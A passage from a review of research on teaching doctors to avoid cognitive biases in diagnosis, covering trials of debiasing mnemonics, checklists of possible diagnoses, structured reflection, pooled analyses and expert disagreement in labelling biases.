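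The first author's involvement may explain the interview results. He had known some of the participants for years and had helped design the tool whose effects he was judging. O'Sullivan and Schofield acknowledge that their own confirmation bias may have affected the results. A better test would randomly assign doctors to use SLOW under observation. Someone who didn't know which doctors had used it would then mark their diagnoses and plans.

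### Training that also taught the medicine

A trial in child psychiatry had a much better result. Jenkins and Youngstrom (2016), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Cognitive Debiasing Improves Assessment and Treatment Selection*, recruited 137 American mental health professionals with an average of 8.6 years' experience. All watched an online presentation on bipolar disorder in children, a condition that involves periods of mania and often of depression. A randomly chosen group also received less than half an hour of debiasing training, which named base-rate neglect, search satisficing, diagnosis momentum and racial bias, and taught ways to avoid them. Everyone then diagnosed four invented patients.

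Trained clinicians made an average of 1.5 errors on the four patients, compared with 3.0 in the control group. The table shows the percentage who made an error on three of them.

| Patient | Bias tested | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girl of 14 with depression, who might also have had mania | Base-rate neglect | 23% | 69% |
| Boy of 7 with mania and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder | Search satisficing | 29% | 59% |
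| Girl of 11 with classic mania | None | 61% | 82% |

The other patient was a boy of 10 with some signs of bipolar disorder, and clinicians had to estimate the probability that he had it. The researchers calculated the right answer with Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability from evidence. About 6% of children at such a clinic have the disorder, so the odds start at 6 to 94, or 0.064. The boy had a relative with the disorder, which multiplies the odds by 2.5, and a raised score on a questionnaire, which multiplies them by 2.3, giving odds of 0.37, or a probability of 27%. Trained clinicians estimated 34% on average and untrained ones 46%.

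The training named the biases that the cases tested, but its large effects on practising clinicians' accuracy cannot be credited to that alone. It also included a mnemonic for the symptoms of mania, symptom checklists and practice with Bayesian reasoning, the method the researchers had used to calculate the 27%. In this report's terms, the training combined bias-specific warnings with content-specific checklists and instruction in how to solve the problem.

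Trained clinicians did better even on the case of the girl with classic mania, which contained no trap. This suggests that they had learned more about mania. If they had merely become readier to diagnose bipolar disorder, their estimates for the boy of 10 would have risen, but they were lower and closer to the calculation. To find out whether the warnings about bias added anything, researchers would need a control group that received the same mnemonic, checklists and Bayesian tools with no mention of bias.

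Jenkins and Youngstrom used paired cases to test for one bias, describing each patient as African American to some clinicians and as white to others, with every other detail the same. The patient's race made no measurable difference to the diagnoses. The training could not have reduced a bias that the cases did not produce, so the trial provides no evidence on whether warnings against racial bias work.

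The trial's uneven group sizes are a little worrying. The control group had 81 members and the trained group only 56, and a fair coin would produce a split this uneven about one time in 25. Another 107 people looked at the study website and did not continue. If busy or less interested clinicians were more likely to abandon the longer presentation, those who finished it would have been unusually keen. The clinicians also took the test straight after the presentation, so the trial can't show how long the improvement lasts.

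### The TWED checklist

Keng Sheng Chew, an emergency physician in Malaysia, and his colleagues wanted a reminder that would suit any patient. They reasoned that a doctor under pressure may intend to check for bias and then forget. *A portable mnemonic to facilitate checking for cognitive errors* (Chew, van Merriënboer and Durning, 2016) describes their solution, a rule that doctors ask four questions whenever they reach a first diagnosis. The questions are whether there is a threat to life or limb (T), what else it could be if the doctor is wrong (W), whether the evidence is sufficient (E), and whether dispositional factors such as tiredness, a busy ward or feelings about the patient are affecting the decision (D). The first two are close to Croskerry's worst-case rule and his question "What else might this be?".

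Chew, Durning and Van Merriënboer (2016) reported the first experiment with the TWED checklist in *Teaching metacognition in clinical decision-making using a novel mnemonic checklist*. They taught the checklist to 21 final-year medical students, while 19 others had a tutorial on reading heart tracings. On a test of five cases, the TWED group averaged 18.5 marks and the control group 12.5, with the TWED group doing better in three of the cases.

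This result is less impressive than it looks because of how the students were scored. *Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias* (Thompson, Bujalka and colleagues, 2023) reports that the assessment measured whether students could think of a second, more serious diagnosis and choose suitable tests and treatment. The 90-minute tutorial had just taught them to ask about serious threats and alternative diagnoses, so students who followed the instruction would gain marks whether or not they had become less biased. Unless some of the patients had nothing serious wrong, the assessment also couldn't penalise students who now suspected serious illness in every patient.

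That tutorial covered biases in general as well as the checklist, and the cases tested anchoring, availability, confirmation bias and search satisficing. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of knowing about biases from the effect of the four questions. The control group also had a tutorial, so the difference is unlikely to have come only from a teacher's attention.

*Investing in the use of a checklist during differential diagnoses consideration* (Chew, van Merrienboer and Durning, 2017) was a larger study with less favourable results. Of its 88 final-year students, 48 had a two-hour tutorial on diagnostic error and the TWED checklist, then used the checklist during a two-week placement. The researchers randomly chose which two of four teaching groups would have the tutorial, but with so few groups, a difference between them could easily be mistaken for an effect of the teaching.

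The test measured how students responded to new information. In one case, a man had chest pain after a blow to the chest. A student who was thinking of ordering an electrocardiogram learned that the lower right side of the man's chest was tender, then rated how useful the test would now be. Students got full marks for the most popular answer among ten experienced emergency physicians and part marks for less popular answers. The scores therefore measured agreement with experts, which is more than awareness of bias but not quite the same as a correct diagnosis.

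The median score was 18.65 out of 30 for the TWED group and 18.15 for the controls, a difference that could be due to chance. The TWED group scored higher than the controls on the first five cases (9.15 against 8.18 out of 15) but not on the last five (9.58 against 9.81). Some students said they had spent so long applying the checklist to the early cases that they had to rush the rest.

Chew and colleagues take this to mean that the checklist helps but takes time. That is plausible, and it matters for busy doctors. But the overall comparison had shown no difference, and splitting the results afterwards makes it more likely that a difference will appear by chance. If the explanation is right, the TWED group should also do better throughout when it has enough time, which the researchers could have tested by giving some students an hour instead of 30 minutes. *Perception of the usability and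 implementation of a metacognitive mnemonic* (Chew, van Merrienboer and Durning, 2019) later examined how usable people found TWED in clinical settings, but did not test whether it made diagnoses more accurate.

### Noticing a bias in the clinic

All these tests used written cases, in which somebody had already selected the relevant facts. In *The effect of cognitive debiasing training among family medicine residents*, Smith and Slack (2015) studied trainee family doctors in consultations with real patients. The trainees attended a workshop on the biases most likely to cause misdiagnosis and practised using forcing strategies. Their supervisors assessed 85 consultations before the workshop and 58 after it.

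| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor agreed with the diagnosis | 74% | 78% |
| Trainee recognised the risk of bias | 51% | 57% |
| Trainee who recognised a risk had an acceptable plan to reduce it | 84% | 100% |
| Supervisor saw a bias that the trainee had missed | 12% | 9% |

Only the improvement in plans was statistically significant. The percentages for plans leave out consultations in which the trainee saw no risk. Across all consultations, trainees both recognised a risk and had an acceptable plan in 42% before the workshop and 57% after it. The study had no control group, so some of this change may be due to the trainees' few extra weeks of experience. A supervisor's agreement is also an imperfect measure of accuracy.

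This study is more useful as a sign of where training falls short, although reviews sometimes group it with the successes. Even before the workshop, trainees who suspected a bias usually knew what to do about it. After the workshop, trainees still failed to recognise a risk of bias in more than four out of ten consultations. If the main difficulty is recognising the risk, more teaching about remedies will help only the doctors who already recognise it.

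Knowledge of biases is much easier to improve. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a long-running course that improved hospital trainees' knowledge and recognition of biases, though the researchers didn't examine whether the trainees made fewer errors. Emergency physicians who attended a workshop also reported becoming better at identifying common biases, but people's ratings of their own judgment are weak evidence, particularly on this subject. *Raising awareness of cognitive biases during diagnostic reasoning* (van Geene, de Groot and colleagues, 2016) describes a Dutch workshop in which 12 students experienced how a distracting detail could lead them to a wrong diagnosis, but were still sceptical about the checklist meant to protect them.

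Reminders such as SLOW and TWED are supposed to avoid the problem of noticing, because doctors apply them to every case. They haven't yet reliably improved accuracy, perhaps because people skip them or because the questions don't supply the missing diagnosis. The large gains in child psychiatry came from training that also taught a good deal of medical knowledge. That pattern fits the knowledge account, though comparing trials with different patients gives much weaker evidence than testing bias training and medical knowledge against each other.

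Recent studies have added little evidence on whether teaching reduces errors. *Effects of a 60-Minute Lecture About Diagnostic Errors for Medical Students* (2024), from a Japanese university, tested students' understanding of biases the day after the lecture and asked whether they found diagnostic errors embarrassing. *Cognitive biases in nursing students' clinical decision-making* (2026) cites a review of 77 studies of bias, only five of which had tested a remedy.

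Teachers still disagree about what these trials show. Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, describes a lecture for first-year emergency medicine trainees and considers the research mixed but generally favourable across a variety of outcomes. *Teaching common cognitive biases and associated errors in veterinary neurologic diagnosis* (2026), however, finds that many current methods have little or no effect on diagnostic accuracy. The choice of outcome could explain much of this disagreement, since a course can teach students about bias without preventing errors. *10 tips for clinical educators in designing and delivering learning experiences* (2026) recommends teaching students about biases and cites the TWED experiment with 40 students in support, but that experiment does not provide enough evidence for the recommendation.

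Researchers already use methods that would allow a better test. In *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 58 medical students 12 cases, some with a distracting detail at the beginning, some with one at the end and some with none. They recorded accuracy, reading time and the number of mistakes linked to the distraction. They were studying how bias works and did not train anyone, but the same cases could show whether trained doctors make fewer of those mistakes and whether training makes them less accurate on cases without a distraction.

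## Trials that compared general debiasing checklists with checklists of medical content

The child psychiatry trial taught clinicians about biases and mania together. Other experiments have separated these two kinds of guidance, using one checklist about the user's own thinking and another about medical content.

*Checklists to Reduce Diagnostic Errors* (Ely, Graber and Croskerry, 2011) strongly influenced both kinds of checklist. Its general checklist is the same for every patient. It begins with routine steps such as "Obtain your own complete medical history", followed by a pause for questions such as "Was I comprehensive?", "Did I consider the inherent flaws of heuristic thinking?" (heuristics are mental shortcuts) and "What is the worst-case scenario?" No item names a particular bias, so the checklist is mostly a generic warning with some sensible actions. Researchers usually call it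 a debiasing checklist.

The differential diagnosis checklists are content-specific because each lists the conditions that could explain a particular complaint. John Ely, a family doctor, wrote them for 46 complaints. The one for a fast heartbeat has 29 entries, starting with anxiety, pain and recent exertion and ending with a rare adrenal tumour. Symbols mark the diagnoses that are dangerous to miss and those that doctors often miss, and a clot in the lung has both.

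Ely and colleagues also proposed a type of checklist that combines facts and actions for a single injury or disease. The one for an injured ankle lists six possible diagnoses, the physical tests to carry out, and pitfalls such as overlooking a fracture near the knee.

Ely used the lists in his own clinic for two years. In one case, a 90-year-old woman with chronic lung disease was still short of breath after treatment for a flare-up. Ely went through the breathlessness checklist with a trainee, which prompted a blood test and then a scan, which showed clots in her lungs. He and his co-authors add that many other checklist reviews changed nothing and many led to further tests with negative results.

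They also doubted how far the comparison with aviation holds. A pilot reads a checklist aloud with a colleague at an obvious moment, just before takeoff. A doctor usually diagnoses alone and in silence, sometimes over weeks, and nobody can see whether the doctor has considered each item on a list.

### The two checklists on the same cases

In the first direct comparison, Shimizu and colleagues tested 188 Japanese medical students in 2011 and 2012. The students read five written cases and quickly wrote down the three most likely diagnoses for each. They then revised their answers twice, once with the debiasing checklist by Ely and colleagues and once with content-specific checklists. Each content-specific checklist contained more than thirty diagnoses for the patient's complaint.

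| Order of checklists | Correct at first | Correct after first checklist | Correct after second checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debiasing, then diagnoses | 60% | 62% | 67% |
| Diagnoses, then debiasing | 53% | 59% | 60% |

The fairest comparison is between the results after the first checklist, because by the last round everyone had seen the diagnoses. The debiasing checklist added 2 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and the checklist of diagnoses added 6. No group answered twice without a checklist, but the students with the debiasing checklist also had a second look at each case and gained little, so a second look probably explains only a small part of the benefit from the diagnoses. The groups came from different universities and the researchers didn't assign them at random, which may be why they started 7 points apart.

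The averages don't show that, with the list of diagnoses, students did better on the three harder cases, such as a torn aorta that looked like ordinary back pain, but worse on the two easier ones than they had with their quick first answers. Some of them must have dropped a correct diagnosis after reading thirty alternatives. This is a kind of overcorrection, although they had received no warning about bias.

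The lists also gave the students a strong hint. The experiment tested only lists that contained the correct diagnosis, and all five correct diagnoses had both the symbol for a dangerous diagnosis and the symbol for one that doctors often miss.

Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues (2019), in *Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation*, gave the debiasing approach a better chance by designing cases to trigger two biases and naming those biases on the checklist. The participants were 61 trainee doctors in Canada, the United States and the Netherlands, 40 in their first year after medical school and 21 senior cardiology trainees. Each interpreted 20 heart tracings (ECGs), each with a short patient history.

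Five of the histories suggested a plausible but wrong diagnosis, to encourage confirmation bias. In one, a triage nurse worried that an 84-year-old had atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm, when the patient had a normal rhythm with some extra beats. Another five tracings showed more than one abnormality, so that a doctor who stopped at the first would miss the rest. The other ten were not designed to mislead.

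After writing an interpretation, participants moved to a new screen to check it in one of three ways, which the researchers had assigned at random. The debiasing group considered five questions, one of which named anchoring, availability, confirmation bias, search satisficing and framing (being swayed by how information is presented). The content group checked six features of the tracing, including its rate and rhythm. The control group read only an instruction to check carefully and make any changes needed. The trial therefore compared a warning that listed biases, a content-specific checklist and a generic warning. All three groups had watched slides about diagnostic error beforehand.

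The table shows the average number of errors per tracing, counting both missed diagnoses and wrong ones.

| | Told to check carefully | Debiasing checklist | Content-specific checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year doctors, no trap | 1.13 | 0.87 | 1.04 |
| First-year doctors, misleading history | 1.84 | 1.75 | 1.34 |
| First-year doctors, several abnormalities | 2.60 | 2.25 | 2.36 |
| Senior trainees, no trap | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
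| Senior trainees, misleading history | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Senior trainees, several abnormalities | 1.23 | 1.20 | 1.29 |

Neither checklist made a statistically significant difference. The first-year doctors, unlike the senior trainees, did slightly better with either checklist, but this difference between the groups could also be due to chance.

First-year doctors in the debiasing group made 0.26 fewer errors than the controls on tracings with no trap, 0.09 fewer on those with a misleading history and 0.35 fewer on those with several abnormalities. This looks more like slightly greater care on all tracings than resistance to particular biases, which should have reduced errors mainly on the tracings with traps. The largest fall in the table, from 1.84 to 1.34 errors, came with the content-specific checklist on the misleading histories. A doctor who has to write down the rhythm is less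 likely to repeat the nurse's guess. But each group had only 11 to 15 first-year doctors, so this is weak evidence at best.

Another weakness of the trial is that the tracings were not paired cases. A tracing with three abnormalities gives even an unbiased doctor more chances for error than a tracing with one, so the high error counts in those rows can't be taken as a measure of search satisficing.

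Participants' behavior on the checking screen may explain most of the result. They changed only 97 of 1,220 interpretations (8%), and those averaged 1.87 errors before the change and 1.86 after. First-year doctors spent about 31 seconds checking and senior trainees about 11. As in the trial of SLOW, people who had already committed to an answer mostly kept it.

AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, points out that the content-specific checklist didn't help, whereas such checklists did help in earlier experiments by Sibbald. Sibbald and colleagues think the difference may be due to the cases, since one of the earlier experiments used harder tracings, with almost three times as many errors per case for a checklist to correct. Similarly, the Japanese students benefited only on hard cases.

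Few of these experiments included patients with nothing wrong, but a later one in the Netherlands did. In that experiment, 42 trainee general practitioners interpreted nine tracings, three of them normal, and a week later interpreted the same nine with either a debiasing or a content-specific checklist. Overall accuracy was 55% without a checklist, 61% with the debiasing checklist and 63% with the content-specific one. Nobody repeated the task without a checklist, so practice could account for the whole gain. Accuracy on the normal tracings did not fall with either checklist, which is weak evidence against overcorrection.

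### When the right diagnosis is not on the list

In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when a checklist of diagnoses omits the correct one. A hospital that prints such a list can't know in advance that it will contain the next patient's diagnosis.

The trial recruited 90 fourth-year medical students in Berlin to diagnose six simulated patients with shortness of breath. The same actor played all six in short video clips. For each patient, students could order any of 30 tests, including blood pressure, a chest X-ray and a recording of the heart, and they stopped when they felt ready to give a diagnosis.

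The researchers randomly assigned the students to three groups. The 30 in the control group only had to name a final diagnosis. Another 31 were asked to write down every diagnosis they considered and then rank them. The remaining 29 were asked to do the same, but also received an alphabetical list of 17 possible causes of breathlessness. Each student in this last group used one of two versions of the list, which included the correct diagnosis for three of the six patients and omitted it for the other three. The diagnoses missing from one version were on the other.

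| | Final diagnosis correct | Student wrote down the right diagnosis as a possibility | Average confidence (10–100) | Time per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 49% | Not recorded | 59 | 2 min 59 s |
| Prompt only | 53% | 69% | 65 | 3 min 28 s |
| List without the right diagnosis | 43% | 66% | 68 | 4 min 20 s |
| List with the right diagnosis | 75% | 89% | 73 | 3 min 52 s |

Students diagnosed three-quarters of the patients correctly when the list included the correct diagnosis, compared with half in the control group. The list did not help when the correct diagnosis was missing. The prompt alone, which amounts to a generic instruction to consider alternatives, made little difference.

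After adjusting for the difficulty of each case, Kämmer and colleagues estimated that students with an incomplete list were 3 percentage points less accurate than the control group, with a 95% confidence interval from 15 points worse to 9 points better. This interval is too wide to tell whether the incomplete list did harm. Students who had only the prompt are arguably a better comparison, because everyone with a list had the same prompt. They were 10 points more accurate than students with an incomplete list, but they had also scored slightly higher on a knowledge test beforehand (61% against 57%), and the gap could still be due to chance.

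The third column may help explain how a list works. When the right diagnosis was on the printed list, students were 20 points more likely to write it down as a possibility than students with only the prompt, and 22 points more likely to choose it in the end. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from bringing the diagnosis to mind. When it was missing from the printed list, students thought of it almost as often as those with only the prompt, but fewer chose it. Perhaps some trusted the printed diagnoses more than their own idea. The numbers are small, though, and this explanation needs to be tested separately.

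By a rough calculation from these figures, a list that includes the right diagnosis for only a third of patients could still raise average accuracy. If the right diagnosis is on the list for a proportion *p* of patients, average accuracy with the list is 0.75*p* + 0.43(1 − *p*). This exceeds the control group's 0.49 when *p* is above about 0.19, and the prompt group's 0.53 when *p* is above about 0.31. Ely and colleagues wanted much fuller coverage, with a set of checklists that covered 99% of patients who are hard to diagnose and each checklist including the cause for 99% of the patients with that complaint. If they met both targets, about 2% of these patients would still have a diagnosis that was on no list.

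More than the average matters to a hospital, however. Diagnoses missing from a real list are likely to be rare ones that doctors may already struggle to think of. The patients in Berlin had textbook forms of common emergencies, so the experiment may understate how badly doctors do when the list omits an unusual disease.

The effect on confidence is more worrying than the effect on accuracy. After adjustment, students with a list were about 10 points more confident than the control group, and the increase was about the same whether or not the list included the correct diagnosis. The researchers had told students that the correct diagnosis might not be on the list, but this generic warning did not keep their confidence in line with their accuracy. Because no group received the list without the warning, it is unknown whether the warning had a smaller effect.

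Checklists for mental disorders seem to have a similar effect. In *An Investigation of Diagnostic Accuracy and Confidence Associated with Diagnostic Checklists*, therapists diagnosed written cases with or without checklists. Those with checklists were more accurate overall and less likely to diagnose a disorder that the patient didn't have, but they also missed more disorders and felt more confident.

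The Berlin experiment provides little evidence that longer lists of possibilities lead to needless tests. Students in every condition ordered between 22 and 24 of the 30 tests on average. But the tests cost nothing and no patient had to undergo them, so students had no reason to order fewer.

### Learning what tells similar diseases apart

A list brings diagnoses to mind, but the doctor still has to choose among them. Sílvia Mamede and her colleagues have focused on that choice, using a procedure that reliably produces availability bias. Doctors first read a case with its diagnosis. They then diagnose new cases that look similar but have other causes, and some wrongly repeat the first diagnosis.

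Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020), in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, describe a 2010 experiment in which availability bias caused errors and structured reflection counteracted it. Structured reflection is a forcing procedure in which the doctor writes down the findings that support the first diagnosis, those that count against it, and those that should be present but aren't. The doctor then does the same for each alternative and judges which diagnosis is most likely. The steps don't mention bias. They resemble the instruction to consider the opposite, but the doctor has to test each possibility against the details of the case.

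Reflecting in this way during diagnosis takes time with every patient. In the 2020 trial, Mamede and colleagues tried to provide the benefit through practice beforehand. They randomly assigned 91 doctors in their second year of internal medicine training at eight Brazilian hospitals to a two-hour session on diseases that cause either long-lasting diarrhoea or jaundice. The doctors worked through the reflection steps on each case and identified the findings that distinguished each disease from similar ones. Then they compared their answers with tables filled in by experts.

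A week later, the doctors took part in what they believed were two separate studies. In the first, they read several cases with diagnoses attached and judged how likely each diagnosis was to be correct. One of the cases was inflammatory bowel disease for a randomly chosen half of the doctors and viral hepatitis for the rest. In the second study, all the doctors diagnosed six new cases. Three resembled bowel disease and three resembled hepatitis, but none of the patients had either disease.

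Each doctor had therefore studied one group of diseases and had recently seen an example from the same group or a different one. The table shows the average scores (1 is perfect) by the group studied and the group of the recent example.

| | Had just seen a look-alike disease | Had not just seen one |
|---|---|---|
| Had studied this group of diseases | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Had studied the other group | 0.24 | 0.36 |

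Doctors who had studied the relevant diseases scored almost the same whether or not they had recently seen a look-alike. Those who had studied the other group of diseases scored 12 points lower after seeing one. On the cases affected by the bias, doctors who had studied the relevant diseases scored 16 points higher than those who had not (95% confidence interval 5 to 27). On the other cases, the difference was 5 points, which could be due to chance. This is one of the few trials that tested a countermeasure on cases without the bias, and the countermeasure did not lower doctors' scores on those cases.

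The errors also suggest that availability was responsible. When doctors had just seen a look-alike, those who had not studied the diseases gave it as their answer 20% of the time, compared with 10% for those who had. This 10-point gap accounts for more than half of the 16-point difference.

The trial partly supports both the bias account and the knowledge account. The doctors' errors depended on what they had read a few minutes earlier, which is hard to describe as anything but bias. Two hours of medical study, with no lesson about bias, made them resistant to it. Mamede and colleagues conclude that doctors are susceptible to bias mainly because they lack knowledge. The trial doesn't quite show that, because no group learned about availability bias instead. It does show that knowledge can protect people from a bias without their having to notice it, and noticing is the hardest step in correcting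 oneself.

Doctors who had studied diarrhoea were still vulnerable to bias on jaundice, so a training programme would need a separate session for each family of similar diseases. The researchers also expect the effect of one session to fade, and compare the training to a vaccine that needs several doses. Even trained doctors scored only 0.40 on these cases, which the researchers had chosen to be difficult.

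### What the pooled results leave open

Lambe, O'Reilly and colleagues (2016), in *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning*, reviewed 28 studies of ways to improve doctors' reasoning, including teaching, checklists and forcing strategies. They found that guided reflection, a family of methods that includes Mamede's, was the most consistently successful, with benefits across five studies. Measures of success varied widely between studies, and most participants were early in their careers. Lambe and two colleagues later tested guided reflection on medical students and found no effect on accuracy, perhaps because students already work through cases deliberately, as Sherbino and colleagues suggested when explaining the results of their seminar.

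In *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022), Staal, Hooftman, Gunput and colleagues combined 29 controlled experiments on 2,732 students and professionals. The results varied widely, with an I² (the estimated share of variation between studies that reflects real differences and not chance) of 70%. Removing three studies in which people had trained with the tool before the test lowered I² to 38%. Across the remaining 26, the tools improved accuracy by an average standardised difference of 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29).

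A standardised difference is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the usual spread of individual scores. If doctors' test scores typically vary by 20 percentage points either side of the average, a difference of 0.20 is 4 points. Staal and colleagues consider a difference of this size small but clinically important, and think hospitals could use such tools routinely.

The review of 26 studies found no significant differences between subgroups and could not identify any feature that made a tool work better. Each subgroup contained few studies, so only a large difference would have been detectable. The result therefore does not show that a debiasing checklist is as good as a list of diagnoses.

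An average can also hide large differences between checklists. In the Berlin experiment, students with a list got 75% right when it contained the answer and 43% when it didn't. The average of the two is 59%, which is 10 points more than the control group. By a rough calculation from the spread of individual answers, that is a standardised difference of 0.20, the same as the pooled figure for all tools. But the entire benefit came from lists that contained the answer.

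Nor can a pooled figure explain why a tool works. Someone with a checklist usually looks at the case again, spends more time on it and reads some new information, and may also read the name of a bias. Any of these could improve the diagnosis. The individual trials are more helpful here:

- Extra time is not enough. The Berlin students spent longest on the patients whose diagnosis was missing from the list, and did worst on them. In *Diagnostic Errors*, a study of trainee oral and maxillofacial surgeons, those with 30 minutes for a set of cases made no fewer errors than those with 15.
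- A second look does little by itself, at least when it comes after a firm answer. The trainees who rechecked heart tracings rarely changed anything.
- Relevant information can help a great deal, but not always. The surgical trainees made no significant gain from lists of diagnoses either.

The effect of naming a bias is the least certain. The heart-tracing trial comes closest to testing it, but the trial was small, its checklist covered five biases, and participants were not told which applied. A better trial would give doctors a warning about the one bias at work, a list of diagnoses, both or neither, with neutral text to equalise reading time. It would also use paired cases and leave the right diagnosis off some of the lists. Nobody in the experiments above had to gather facts from a real patient while others waited, which is still typical of the field. *Two decades of diagnostic safety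 research*, a 2025 overview, describes research on how doctors think as based mainly on experiments and simulations.

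## Case reviews and field studies: whether anyone can tell which bias was at work

Researchers who write a test case know which bias it should trigger, because they chose it. But before a hospital can warn its doctors about anchoring in particular, somebody has to review its past errors and judge that anchoring was the cause.

### Experts judging the same cases

Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, tested whether experts can tell which bias was at work. They recruited 37 physicians from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, who probably knew more about cognitive bias than most doctors. Each physician read eight accounts of how a doctor had reached a diagnosis and picked out the biases from a list. The cases were ambiguous, so a careful doctor could easily have settled on the wrong diagnosis.

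Each case had two versions, with the same reasoning but different endings. The patient's later course implied that the diagnosis was right in one version and wrong in the other. Every physician read four cases with each type of ending.

| | Ending implied a correct diagnosis | Ending implied a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Judged that the doctor had made a diagnostic error | 8% | 60% |
| Average number of biases named per case | 1.75 | 3.45 |

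The first row comes from *#KeyLIMEPodcast 109*, Sherbino's post for a medical education podcast. Sherbino co-wrote the study that his co-host, Jason Frank, reviewed for the post.

The physicians barely agreed on which biases were present. Knowing that one physician had found anchoring in a case would hardly help predict whether another had. Kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For the individual biases, it ranged from 0.000 to 0.044.

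Frank goes too far in suggesting that the subject is not truly teachable if experts can't agree on the biases in a given case. The cases were short and ambiguous, and nobody could ask the doctors in them what they had been thinking. Experts might agree more about the doctor who found a broken heel and never examined the spine. Overlap between labels such as anchoring and premature closure could also explain some of the disagreement, although the physicians could choose both. Still, a bias-specific warning has to use one of these labels, and the person or AI model choosing it may well choose the wrong one.

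Physicians named individual biases between 73% and 125% more often when the case ended badly, even though the doctor had done exactly the same things. The outcome gave them little reason to do so. An outcome can be fair evidence about reasoning that a reviewer can't see, but these reviewers could read how the doctor had reached the diagnosis, and in an ambiguous case a wrong answer is weak evidence of bad thinking.

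Hindsight may distort reviews of real cases more than it distorted judgments in this experiment. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* also found that hindsight affected doctors' judgments of written cases, in acute care. The paper suggests that its short texts may have understated the problem. A full patient file gives reviewers more places to find a warning sign, such as a slight change on a heart tracing that meant little at the time.

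### Counting the causes of real errors

In *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005) analysed 100 diagnostic errors found through autopsies, quality checks and voluntary reports. Ninety of the patients were injured, 33 of whom died. The researchers examined the records and, where possible, interviewed the doctors. They found cognitive causes in 74% of the cases and system problems, such as poor communication or inefficient procedures, in 65%. Most cases had several causes, with an average of 5.9 in the 93 cases where the researchers found any fault. Premature closure was the most common cause, while inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

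These case reviews give a hospital only weak reason to warn its doctors about premature closure. Everyone who reviewed the cases knew that the diagnosis had been wrong, and in the 2017 experiment that knowledge alone doubled the number of biases experts named. Premature closure also nearly restates the error. Almost any doctor who settles on a wrong diagnosis has stopped considering alternatives, whether from haste, because of a misleading note, or because the doctor knew little about the right diagnosis.

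A review of errors alone also can't show how often the same reasoning leads doctors to the right answer. *Relating Faults in Diagnostic Reasoning With Diagnostic Errors and Patient Harm* (Zwaan, Thijs and colleagues, 2012) avoided this problem by including patients for whom nothing had gone wrong. Four experienced specialists reviewed the records of 247 patients with breathlessness at five Dutch hospitals. They compared each record with diagnostic steps that a panel of recently retired specialists had agreed on, and noted faults such as a missing test or a misread result.

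| | Diagnostic error or harm | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one fault in reasoning | 44 | 119 | 163 |
| No fault | 10 | 74 | 84 |
| All patients | 54 | 193 | 247 |

The specialists found faulty reasoning in the care of 81% of the 54 patients with an error or harm, but also in the care of 62% of the other patients. In one of those other cases, the doctor failed to order a heart tracing for a patient with an abnormal heart rate, but the patient turned out not to have a rhythm disorder. Someone who reviewed only the 54 patients might have blamed the faulty reasoning for what happened to them.

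Faulty reasoning probably causes some harm. An error or harm affected 27% of patients whose records contained a fault in reasoning and 12% of the rest. *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions*, a systematic review, includes a study of 40 pathologists in which biases occurred in 52% of incorrect cases and 21% of correct ones.

Hindsight could still explain part of the Dutch result. Records with a diagnostic error contained an average of 4.7 faults, compared with 1.9 in the others, and the specialists could often see what had happened to the patient. Zwaan and colleagues argued in 2012 that hindsight had little effect, because most of the records with faults had no bad outcome. The specialists therefore didn't need a bad outcome to find a fault, but they may still have looked harder when there was one, as the later experiment suggests.

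The Dutch researchers also interviewed 48 of the doctors about their decisions and classified the causes of 476 faults. They attributed 58% to "mistakes", meaning the doctor had acted deliberately without realising the action was wrong. Slips and lapses, such as forgetting to order a test, accounted for 26%. In another 12%, the doctor had done the check and only failed to record it.

The "mistakes" had different causes. One doctor, new to the job, didn't know that giving antibiotics first would spoil the patient's sputum test, so a warning about bias would not have helped. Another skipped a blood test for clots because a different diagnosis already seemed most likely. This looks like premature closure, but a standard scoring rule called for the test, and the doctor may not have known it. Even with the doctor's own explanation, it is hard to tell bias from lack of knowledge.

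### Disagreement about whether there was an error

Reviewers often disagree on whether a doctor made an error at all. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* examined 2,064 consultations in English general practice. At least one of the two reviewers thought the doctor had missed an opportunity to diagnose the patient in 207 of them, but both independently thought so in only 35 (17%). They agreed much more often when they reviewed the records together, on 89 of 105.

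Discussion can make people agree without making them more accurate. In *Factors contributing to patient safety incidents in primary care*, a French study, the investigators agreed fairly well with each other about the main type of cause (kappa 0.685) but hardly at all with an expert (0.028). The members of a hospital committee that always agrees may simply have learned to use the same labels.

In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (2026), Marx, Hofmann and colleagues reviewed the records of 347 randomly selected patients at five Swiss hospitals, reading each record in chronological order to try to limit hindsight. They found diagnostic errors in 52 patients (15%). The two reviewers had independently agreed on only 18 of these. They disagreed about another 48 patients and decided after discussion, with help from senior colleagues, that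 32 of them had experienced an error.

The most common contributing factor, in 77% of the patients with an error, was that doctors failed to consider the correct diagnosis or were slow to do so. In 60%, they failed to order a necessary test or ordered it late, and in half they gave too much weight to another diagnosis. Most of these categories describe what the doctors did but not why. This makes them less useful for writing a bias-specific warning, but leaving the cause open may be wise, since a doctor can fail to consider the right diagnosis because of anchoring, availability, tiredness or ignorance. A list of possible diagnoses could help in any of these cases, without anyone having to decide which one applied.

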